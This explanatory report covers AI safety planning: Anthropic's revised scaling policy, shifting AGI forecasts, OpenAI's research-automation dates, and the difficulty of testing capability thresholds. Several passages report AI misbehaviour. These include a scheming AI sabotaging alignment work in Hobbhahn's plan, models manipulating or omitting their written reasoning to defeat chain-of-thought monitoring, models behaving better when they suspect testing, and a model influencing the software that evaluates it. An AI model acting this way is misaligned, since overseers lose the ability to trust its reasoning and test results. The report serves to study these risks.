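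On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models to let safety and security measures catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The roadmap's dates did not require this, since they apply only to the safety work. A pause on releases can allow time for safeguards against misuse, but it does less for security, because a thief can steal a model that the company uses only internally.

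### Two outside assessments

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, disliked the new policy at first but warmed to it on closer study. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, they argue that the roadmap makes the company's plans easier to judge. Under the old policy, Anthropic had promised to meet ASL-4 standards without properly defining them or explaining how it would reach them. Specific near-term goals let outsiders ask whether a plan is realistic and whether the company is making progress. Williams and Freund also think it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain a promise it wouldn't carry out.

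They were less happy that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version. They also feared that other companies would copy the looser commitments but not the openness. One remedy they suggested was for Anthropic to promise minimum staffing or spending for its roadmap goals. What happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team shows why this might help, since Anthropic's roadmap likewise sets dates for results but no minimum for staff or money.

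Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, was harsher. His *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". For outsiders, he argues, the point of the AI Safety Levels was that Anthropic would have to do what it had agreed to do, even if this turned out to be expensive, or else admit that it hadn't. A list of goals that the company can change at any time doesn't bind it this way, so readers have to trust Anthropic's intentions. He also expected the change to weaken the pressure on other developers.

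Karnofsky replies that the older promises never really bound companies. He doesn't believe any leading company would stop for long on its own because of such a policy, and he thinks one with little interest in safety would drop the promise as soon as keeping it hurt the company. If so, Anthropic has given up less than Mowshowitz thinks. But a promise that a company will probably break can still be useful if breaking it is embarrassing. Karnofsky relies on embarrassment to make the roadmap work, so he can't dismiss its effect on the older promises. He can still argue that embarrassment works better when people believe they can avoid it by doing the job.

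By August, Mowshowitz had become much more positive about the Risk Reports, in which Anthropic had disclosed a series of awkward mistakes that it could have kept quiet. He still thought Anthropic wasn't close to completing all the goals for automated research, and that completing them wouldn't be enough. Strong security protects against theft and perhaps against misuse by insiders, but it does little to stop a small group from gaining too much power, to slow down progress that has become too fast for society to handle, or to keep people in control of AI systems more capable than they are.

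Anthropic has since met its goals for red-teaming and the security projects, so the first part of that judgment is partly out of date. The second part is an objection to the choice of goals, so meeting more of them doesn't address it, and the only recent addition that deals directly with the speed of AI progress is a policy paper.

### Dates as forecasts, and deadlines that start with an event

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI combines capability levels and dates in another way. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Williams and Freund point out that the Code builds on company policies such as Anthropic's. Under the Code, a developer divides serious risks into tiers, describes the safeguards each tier requires, and estimates when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier its models have reached.

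A forecast of when a model will reach the next capability tier helps the developer decide when to start building safeguards, which a capability-based milestone leaves open. The safeguards are still due when a model reaches the tier, whatever the forecast date. If they take eighteen months to build and the tier has a 30% chance of arriving within that time, starting now leaves a 30% chance that they won't be ready, and waiting raises that risk. Revising the forecast changes the start date but not the safety requirement.

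Developers are well placed to make these estimates because they know their own training plans. But they also have a reason to give dates that are too late, since an early estimate is an argument for spending money now. A regulator could discourage this by comparing past estimates with what happened, but it couldn't start until a model had reached the tier and people agreed that it had. Anthropic, by contrast, has publicly committed in its roadmap to finishing particular pieces of work, though it gives no probability for its forecast of automated research.

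Anthropic's policy also sets deadlines that start when a specified event occurs. If the company determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has publicly analyzed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. It has 90 days to update the public constitution after it deploys a model trained on a new version. Nobody has to forecast when the event will occur, and once it does, everyone involved can work out the exact due date. Such deadlines suit documents, which take weeks to write and are still useful if they come a little late. They would be a very poor fit for protection against theft, because a thief could take the weights on the first day.

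## How plans were re-dated as forecasts changed

Any plan with a date relies on a forecast, even if it is unwritten. When the forecast changes, the planner has to decide whether to *re-date* the plan, or move its target date. A team can easily re-date a report that takes six weeks to write, but not a secure building that is half finished. How well calendar deadlines work therefore depends on how often forecasts change, how far they move, and whether they move back.

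Since 2022, many forecasters have moved their AGI dates earlier by ten years or more. In 2025, some of the best-known forecasters moved their dates later by several years, then moved them earlier again in 2026.

### Surveys and long-range forecasts

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2022, their combined forecast gave an even chance that by 2060 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, that date moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047. The same survey also asked the similar-sounding question of when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the answer was 2116, so a planner could have cited the same experts for either date.

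AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024. According to Todd, the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open math problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Forecast timelines for AGI shortened even more on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. In 2020, its users expected AGI in about fifty years. By the end of 2024, they gave it an even chance of arriving by 2031.

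Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, shaped much of the early debate. She estimated how much computing power training a transformative AI system would take, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when someone could afford it. Her forecast centered on the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with anticipating that AI would keep improving as developers used more computing power, but no longer considers its main forecast date plausible. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by August 2022.

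Her forecasts for 2026 became outdated even faster. On 14 January, she predicted how long a task AI would be able to complete by the end of the year. By 5 March, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the prediction already felt much too conservative. A model released two and a half months after the previous leader had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five. The measurement was very uncertain, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours, but she still thought her prediction was too low.

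### The authors of *AI 2027*

The most useful record of changing forecasts comes from a group that expected AGI early. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding and then reaches superintelligence, all during 2027. Its co-authors Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland later listed their past median forecasts for AGI in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They define AGI as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all intellectual work.

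| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2022 (Lifland: July) | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The April 2026 dates are approximate because the group reported only that both medians had moved about a year and a half earlier.

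When the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had already moved to 2028. The authors kept the story in 2027 because he still thought that was the most likely year and because, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, "it would be annoying to change". The most likely year often comes before the median, since AGI can arrive decades later than expected but not decades earlier. In early 2026, several newspapers compared the old most likely year with a new median and so reported a longer delay than the authors had forecast. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years since publication.

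Even so, both men's forecasts lengthened considerably. Kokotajlo's median went from about two and a half years away in January 2025 to almost five years away a year later.

Kokotajlo's reasons included an argument about the gap between test performance and real programming, and signs that models were gaining less from their initial training on text. In July, Lifland moved his date later, partly because the group had corrected its forecasting model. He moved it later again in November because a new model was producing later dates. People outside the group were also becoming less confident that AGI would come very soon. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argued that AI would probably need a breakthrough well above the existing trend to fully automate AI research before 2028.

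#### The return to 2027

By April 2026, the AI Futures Project was moving its dates earlier again. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that can take over coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They now estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months, down from five and a half.

Kokotajlo also lowered the target. He had thought that before AI could take over coding, it would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with an 80% success rate. He was impressed enough by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, to reduce this to one year. Cutting the target by a factor of three removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at the doubling time he now assumes. A good part of the revision came from a change in his judgment about what the milestone requires, which no measurement could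 settle.

In August, the forecasts moved slightly earlier again, and the authors felt a little more confident. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo extrapolated from time horizons, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue, and got nearly the same date each time.

That confidence lasted less than three months. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then. Different methods can agree and still share a mistake, especially when one person chooses the inputs to all of them.

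All the authors now expected a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed AI down. They define it roughly as AI so good at research that a company would rather have it than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it earliest, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

METR was unsure of the pace behind this revision and would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thought people were overreacting. He had endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but grew less comfortable with them, partly because Anthropic might have been giving its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would explain some of the acceleration.

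Tadepalli also doubted the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff had reported. In informal polls, they had said that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. He calculated that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. OpenAI had asked its own researchers what they would trade for the latest AI, and he calculated that their answers implied a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

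Tadepalli's other main objection was that evidence about AI research doesn't show how quickly AI would master other fields, where the data it needs might take a long time to collect. If he is right, a planner worried about superintelligence has more time than the November forecast suggests. This objection is less helpful to a security team, because a model that can only do AI research is already worth stealing.

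### Are forecasts steady enough?

Forecasts changed more than the measured trend in AI did. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin says he was preparing a video on why experts' timelines had lengthened, but opinion reversed as he finished the research. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 tests of AI, AI improved at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times as fast from September 2024 through mid-2026. Progress was therefore fast throughout the period when Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed their dates back.

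That steadiness is easier to see in hindsight. Todd recalls that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so his predictions often fell halfway between the faster and slower trends. Forecasters also have to judge how a test score relates to the ability they care about, which the index doesn't show.

Changing forecasts would have made it hard to plan around the medians. Suppose a planner started a three-year security project in January 2026, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030. She would have expected to finish almost two years before AGI. By November, when she was less than a third of the way through, he and his colleagues put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35–65%, and her project would still run until January 2029.

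However, the group's warning that AGI might come soon hardly changed. In January 2026, when Kokotajlo's median forecast was later than at any time since 2020, the AI Futures Project still thought that people should prepare for AGI to arrive soon and that nobody could confidently name the year. A planner who asked whether AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027 would have had the same answer throughout. The plans discussed below mostly treat an early date as possible and set out what would have to be ready by then.

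When a forecast shortens, a planner can try to do the same work sooner, do less work by the same date, or adopt a different aim. These choices have very different effects, but readers may not be able to tell from a new date alone which one the planner has made.

### Hobbhahn's request for a short-timeline plan

In January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published *What's the short timeline plan?* He thought AI might be able to replace a top researcher at a leading company by 2027, and he couldn't find a detailed public plan for that case. He asked others to write one and offered a rough version of his own.

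His forecast went year by year.

| Year | What Hobbhahn expected |
|---|---|
| 2025 | AI reliably does machine-learning tasks that take people two to four hours |
| 2026 | AI reliably does eight-hour tasks and sometimes produces research good enough for a top conference |
| 2027 | AI can replace a top researcher at an AI company |
| 2028 | Companies run between 10,000 and a million automated researchers |
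| 2029 | AI can do more than 95% of the economically valuable tasks of 2024 |
| 2030 | Billions of AI systems with superhuman general abilities work throughout society |

This was his median scenario, but he only asked readers to give it more than a 10% chance. He thought that was likely enough that someone should have a plan for it.

Hobbhahn then named two conditions without which he expected a catastrophe. By the time AI can replace a top researcher, its weights and the company's research secrets must have at least SL4 security, one level below the strictest standard. The first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research must also not be successfully *scheming*, or secretly pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate. The developer would be relying on that AI to make the next generation safe, and a scheming AI could sabotage the work.

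Both conditions are capability-based milestones. The 2027 date limits which safety methods planners can count on. With only two or three years left, Hobbhahn assumed no major breakthroughs in alignment and no important international treaty. He also assumed the company would accept a delay of at most three months. Those assumptions leave planners with improved versions of existing methods, such as better tests, closer monitoring and stronger security.

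His main defense was to read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works. He wanted developers to accept up to double the cost for ordinary uses, and up to five times the cost for high-stakes ones, to keep this reasoning honest and readable. Other AI systems would check it for signs of scheming. If the reasoning became unreadable, developers would rely mainly on *control*, meaning safeguards designed to work even if the model is trying to get around them.

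Hobbhahn had therefore cut the work to fit the date. He compared this to adding brakes to a car without yet thinking about seat belts or airbags. A reduced plan can still be a good one, because a team that gives up on a breakthrough can move the people pursuing it to monitoring. But such a plan only gains time. Hobbhahn hoped to use the first AI systems that could be trusted to do research for the rest of the alignment work, much as Leike had hoped to.

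Hobbhahn's forecast held up fairly well through 2026. If "reliably" means succeeding 80% of the time, the best models reached three-hour tasks in April, and Todd thought they were on course for about six hours by the end of the year, a little short of the eight hours Hobbhahn forecast. Original research results in mathematics went well beyond the level of a good conference paper.

The safeguards have fared worse. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reports Pachocki's explanation that advanced models can manipulate their written reasoning and sometimes complete complicated tasks without writing any. Hobbhahn's plan allowed for this decline, but developers may need his fallback at about the time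 he expected AI to replace top researchers.

### Amodei's goal for interpretability

Hobbhahn assumed that interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, would not produce a major breakthrough by 2027. Three months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed to get to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, a goal that probably required such a breakthrough.

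Researchers had some reason for optimism. They had learned to find *features*, patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to ideas people can recognize, and had identified over 30 million of them in one medium-sized model. They had also begun to trace how features combine into steps of reasoning. In one experiment, a team gave a model a hidden flaw, and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools.

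Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so the 30 million found would be at most about 3% of them. He compared the long-term aim to a brain scan for AI models that would reveal a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He would "bet strongly" on reaching it within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

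On these estimates, the full scan would come at least three years after people might first need it. The 2027 goal is at the early end of the forecast for AI, well before he expected the science to mature. It may not contradict his other estimate, since a tool could detect most problems without being as good as the scan he described, but the gap is large enough that the goal looks more like a statement of need than a prediction of when the work would be done.

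Amodei mainly wanted more researchers working on interpretability so that the same work would be done sooner. He said Anthropic was "doubling down" on it, and he urged other companies, academics and neuroscientists to join. He also proposed a way to delay the danger. If export controls on chips gave democracies a lead of one or two years over China, they could spend part of it improving interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

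It is hard to judge whether Anthropic has met the goal, partly because of its wording. To know whether a method detects "most" problems, researchers would need a fairly complete list of them, but the method is meant to find those problems in the first place. They can plant known flaws in a model and count how many the tools reveal, but naturally occurring flaws may be harder to find. "By 2027" could also mean before the year begins or before it ends.

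The closest goal on Anthropic's later roadmap, which the company has since retired, was only to use interpretability tools in its alignment assessments. Using a tool in every assessment is progress, but it doesn't show that the tool would catch most of a model's problems.

### OpenAI's dates for automating research

In October 2025, while forecasts were lengthening, OpenAI announced two ambitious dates. Sam Altman said during a livestream that it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. The Information described the dates, which Pachocki had also given, as OpenAI's "very specific prediction". Altman also called them core goals of the company's research program. A reader could therefore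 take March 2028 as a possibility, a forecast or a target, and a safety planner would need to treat each differently.

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as able to do clearly specified research work under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's AI agents were doing 3.1 standard workdays of activity for every workday of human labor.

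That figure measures how long the agents ran, so it doesn't show that they produced three times as much useful research. They also still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers rarely gave agents high-level planning. This fits the word "intern" reasonably well, though OpenAI chose the definition and did the measuring.

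These dates are later than those in OpenAI's 2023 plan. Leike's schedule called for an automated alignment researcher to be mostly finished by mid-2026. Around then, OpenAI had an automated intern and expected a full researcher about twenty months later. AI had advanced faster than most people forecast, but it was still behind the schedule the alignment plan depended on.

More importantly, the dates are for different goals. In 2023, OpenAI set a deadline for solving the core problems of aligning superintelligence, with the automated researcher as a step toward that goal, while the 2028 date is for building the researcher itself. OpenAI says such a system could also work on safety and alignment, but it has given no date by which that work must succeed. If the company builds the researcher in March 2028 and alignment then takes the one year Leike allowed, the solution would come in March 2029.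 During that year, the same system could also help build more powerful AI.

OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't yet know how to reach fully self-improving AI that remains aligned, and that it "cannot assume" safety work will keep pace. Pachocki went further, writing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Yet he also thought the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly was the need to build defenses. Kahn called this reasoning circular because the proposed answer to powerful AI is more powerful AI.

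The 2023 deadline was for a safety team to finish its work before superintelligence arrived, while the new one is for a whole company to build the kind of AI that many safety plans treat as a danger point. The new date is still useful to other planners, because a security team that must finish before research is automated now knows when one leading developer aims to automate it. The team shouldn't treat March 2028 as the earliest possible date, though, because OpenAI could succeed early or a competitor could get there first.

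### Organizations that changed their aim

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had worked on the theory of alignment for longer than almost anyone. In January 2024, it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of its own research. It thought the field was very unlikely to solve alignment in time, so it tried to persuade governments to stop the development of more powerful AI.

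A planner whose research would take longer than the time left can look for easier research, as Hobbhahn did, or try to delay dangerous AI. MIRI chose to seek a delay, based as much on how hard it thought alignment was as on when it expected AGI. An organization with the same AGI timeline but more confidence in the research could reasonably have continued it.

The AI Futures Project drew a similar conclusion from its November 2026 forecast. Lifland and colleagues thought companies were not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that China would probably be able to steal the method for training one. They therefore called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They didn't publish a faster research schedule because they didn't believe one would be enough.

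In April 2025, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, decided to focus on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, because it thought AGI could come by 2030. It kept its earlier material on other problems but planned to put much less new effort into them. The organization had long considered AI risk important, but the nearer date made it more urgent than problems that would still be there in ten years.

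Career choice is less sensitive to small changes in a forecast than a project deadline is. A career lasts decades, so advice to work on AI can make sense whether AGI comes in 2028 or 2035. The difference would still matter a great deal to a student choosing between a one-year fellowship and a six-year doctorate.

### Did anyone move a plan later?

In principle, planners who bring a deadline forward when AGI looks closer should also be willing to push it back when AGI looks further away. Forecasts of AGI's arrival moved later in 2025, which offered a test of whether planners would do so.

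None of the plans described here was clearly postponed because forecasts had moved later. OpenAI announced its 2026 and 2028 dates when Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts were near their latest point of the period. Anthropic's February 2026 roadmap treated early 2027 as a plausible date for automated research. Anthropic postponed its study of extreme security in May 2026, but it did so to free staff for more urgent work, and forecasters were by then moving their dates earlier. OpenAI's automated researcher is due later than Leike had hoped, but his team and its schedule no longer existed by 2025.

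Part of the explanation is that planners use the early part of a forecast when they most want to avoid finishing late, and that part may move less than the median. For example, if the date by which Kokotajlo gave AGI a 25% chance of having arrived had always been half as far away as his median, it would have moved from about April 2026 to mid-2028 between January 2025 and January 2026. His median moved by three and a half years over the same period, but a planner who accepted a 25% chance of being late would still have gained a little over two years.

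She might have been wise not to use them. Within three months, the same forecasters moved their dates earlier again, and a team that had cancelled a chip order or sent staff to other projects would have had to undo the change. When a decision is hard to reverse, it makes sense to wait and see if a new forecast lasts, whether it is longer or shorter. A researcher who drops a promising five-year project after one alarming report may not be able to restart it if the report turns out to be wrong.

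Tadepalli thought people were changing their minds in a suspiciously one-sided way. If planners react to every sign of faster progress and ignore every sign of slower progress, their horizons will keep shrinking even when the evidence hasn't changed on balance. They will end up with a series of short projects and nobody working on slow ones, such as specialized chips or training new researchers. Slow projects are also the hardest to adjust when forecasts change, and the AI Futures Project now tries to revise its forecast every quarter.

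## Whether anyone can tell that a capability level has been reached

A team that has promised a safeguard "before any model can automate AI research" has to notice in time that this is about to happen, though it doesn't have to forecast the date. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that nobody should count on a clear signal. It was a reply to people who wanted to wait for a sign that AGI was near before working on alignment.

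Yudkowsky began with a psychology experiment from 1968, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded to the smoke, but only 10% did when two actors in the room pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks people hold back mainly because they don't want to look foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it gets people out of the building because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

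In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky expected many signs of AI progress but none that would make people agree AGI was near. The impressive tasks that AI masters first tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned mostly that a machine could play chess without general intelligence. A skeptic can explain away each new success in the same way. Some leading researchers had said they would not believe AGI was close until they could see how to build it with their current tools, which would leave almost no time to prepare.

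A capability threshold is meant to serve as the alarm that Yudkowsky's essay said was missing. A company names an ability in advance and promises to act when a model has it, so nobody looks foolish for reacting. One reader of the essay suggested something similar, noting that people respond to fire alarms because they have practiced since childhood. The company's task is easier than the one Yudkowsky described because it only has to recognize one ability in its own models and get a few officials to agree.

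When a model reached a threshold, Anthropic also planned to use the evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. By February 2026, it had concluded that this mostly hadn't worked. Its models had come close to thresholds without clearly passing them, leaving them in a *zone of ambiguity*, where tests can't show whether a model is above or below a threshold. Anthropic adopted the safeguards anyway, but because of its own doubts, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same. Yudkowsky's prediction therefore held up fairly well for the wider world, even though one company acted without an agreed signal.

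### The 2024 review

Anthropic found weaknesses in its testing well before any model came close to a threshold. In its October 2024 review of the policy's first year, it reported a minor delay of three days, which staff had used to improve *elicitation*, or getting a model to perform as well as it can. Some tests still lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Without these, a model looks weaker than it is, so a rushed test is more likely to miss a threshold than to raise a false alarm.

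The sixfold safety buffer, which Anthropic dropped at the same time, was harder to verify because testers would have to know where the danger begins, which is what they are trying to find out. Anthropic thought that rough predictions carried minimal risk while abilities were improving smoothly, but accepted that it might need numerical predictions later.

### The ASL-3 decision of May 2025

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic explained that its policy called for the stricter safeguards if a model had reached the capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

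Much of the doubt came from a trial, reported in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

| Help available | Score | Compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
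| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 times |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold for this test | 70% | 2.8 times |

Opus 4 scored below the threshold, but the margin of error ran from 50% to 76%, so the true score could have been above it. However, every participant made critical mistakes. Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-3 for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4.

Anthropic could also act early because it had already started preparing the safeguards. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that it expected one of its next models to need them, even though Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not. Using them before they were clearly necessary gave staff time to test and improve them. Anthropic added that it might remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

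Nine months later, Anthropic still had "significant uncertainty" about how much risk Opus 4 posed. By then it had adopted a simpler rule of applying ASL-3 to any model whose general capabilities matched or exceeded those of Opus 4. Automated tests can make that comparison quickly. Anthropic kept the more expensive planning trial for weaker models, where the result could still change the decision. The rule is practical, but it puts the line between ASL-2 and ASL-3 at the capability level where Anthropic became unsure about the risk, which may be some way below the level at which models become dangerous.

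### Why quick biology tests stopped helping

Quick biology tests were useful only as long as models did badly on them. A low score is good evidence that a model can't help much with making a biological weapon, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it can, because someone with excellent advice may still fail in the laboratory.

Models now outscore human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images. The experts score 22.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%, but Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had judged not to need ASL-3 safeguards, scored 39.7%. Because both models easily beat the experts, the test can't show which of them needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic now reports the results only to track the trend.

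It is hard to judge the danger from such scores. Anthropic doesn't know how skilled an attacker would be, and it has to test models on safer substitutes for the real tasks. Experts also disagree about how much *tacit knowledge* matters, which is the practical skill people gain by doing laboratory work rather than reading about it. That disagreement affects how to interpret studies done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology questions and computing tasks and found that AI helped them a great deal, but none of the tasks involved handling living cells.

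### A trial in a real laboratory

A more direct test is to put novices in a laboratory and see what they can do. Anthropic supported an extensive trial of this kind, which it did not name, but found the results ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The largest published trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), had the same problem.

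The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone for four hours a day on five tasks modeled on the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The only instruction they received was safety training and an introduction to using AI. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

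| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate the researchers had assumed for the three core tasks together | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Actual success rate for the three core tasks together | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Success rate for growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI made no clear difference to the main result. It may have helped with individual steps, since the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

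These results are only partly reassuring about the models of mid-2025. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Some participants may also have used the models poorly. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model identify what went wrong.

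The models in the trial were also going out of date while it ran. Participants gained access to GPT-5 in early August and to Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the end. One of the trial's leaders, writing for METR (2026), counted four launches of new frontier models during the study. The results came out on 18 February 2026, after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year, whereas a company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. A company therefore can't use a trial on this scale to find out, before its newest model goes on sale, whether that model has reached a threshold.

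A trial can still help people interpret quick tests. The METR article proposes running one about every six months to check what high test scores mean in practice. This trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of developing some biology tests, and the article describes skilled staff as a bigger constraint than money. The trial also seems to have reduced disagreement among forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* found that their estimates of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range after they saw the results and one another's forecasts.

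The proposal works only if a company can tighten its safeguards when a trial finds a problem after release. A company can do this for a model on its own servers, but not for one whose weights it has published.

### Ruling out automated research

Testers can ask a model to do some AI research to see whether it can automate the work, so they don't need a dangerous experiment. But the ability is hard to test because research jobs are long and loosely defined, whereas most tests set short tasks with clear goals. Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold, for example, concerns replacing an entry-level researcher, who can manage a vague project for weeks.

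Anthropic therefore used the short tasks to rule the ability out, since a model that failed enough of them surely couldn't do the whole job. This stopped working with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model, its scores had roughly reached the cutoff below which Anthropic could easily rule the threshold out. Anthropic also surveyed 18 employees who were among the model's heaviest users, and none believed it could do an entry-level researcher's job. The company concluded that Opus 4.5 was below the threshold but that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult".

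Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. It scored 0.613 on one set of research tasks, just above a cutoff of 0.6 that the tests' designer had chosen by judgment. On another test, an experimental set of tools more than doubled the model's performance, so its ordinary results may have understated what it could do. Anthropic based its decision mainly on staff impressions and a new survey of 16 employees. The company reported that none of the 16 thought the model had reached the threshold.

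#### METR's criticism of the survey

The survey was weak evidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each thought there was a 40% chance would have given the same result as sixteen who thought it was impossible.

Five employees had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. METR also worried that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result, though it had no reason to think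 that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five. Anthropic had also told staff, in the survey's title and introduction, that the survey would help the company decide whether the model had reached the threshold.

METR also questioned the threshold itself. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people chose the direction of research, progress could still speed up enormously. So even if a company correctly found that its model hadn't fully automated research, it could be wrong to conclude that the risk was low.

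METR nevertheless agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. It relied partly on its own tests and partly on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. That is better evidence than the survey, but much of it didn't exist when Anthropic had to decide whether to release the model.

In *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), Mowshowitz supported the model's release but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down and wasn't on track to be reliable for Opus 5. He explains that models may also behave better when they suspect they are being tested, which makes the results harder to interpret. Under time pressure, Anthropic's staff had also used Opus 4.6 to help fix the software that was testing it. Anthropic didn't think this had created a significant risk, but it recognized that a misaligned model could use such access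 to influence its own results.

#### Ways to avoid the judgment

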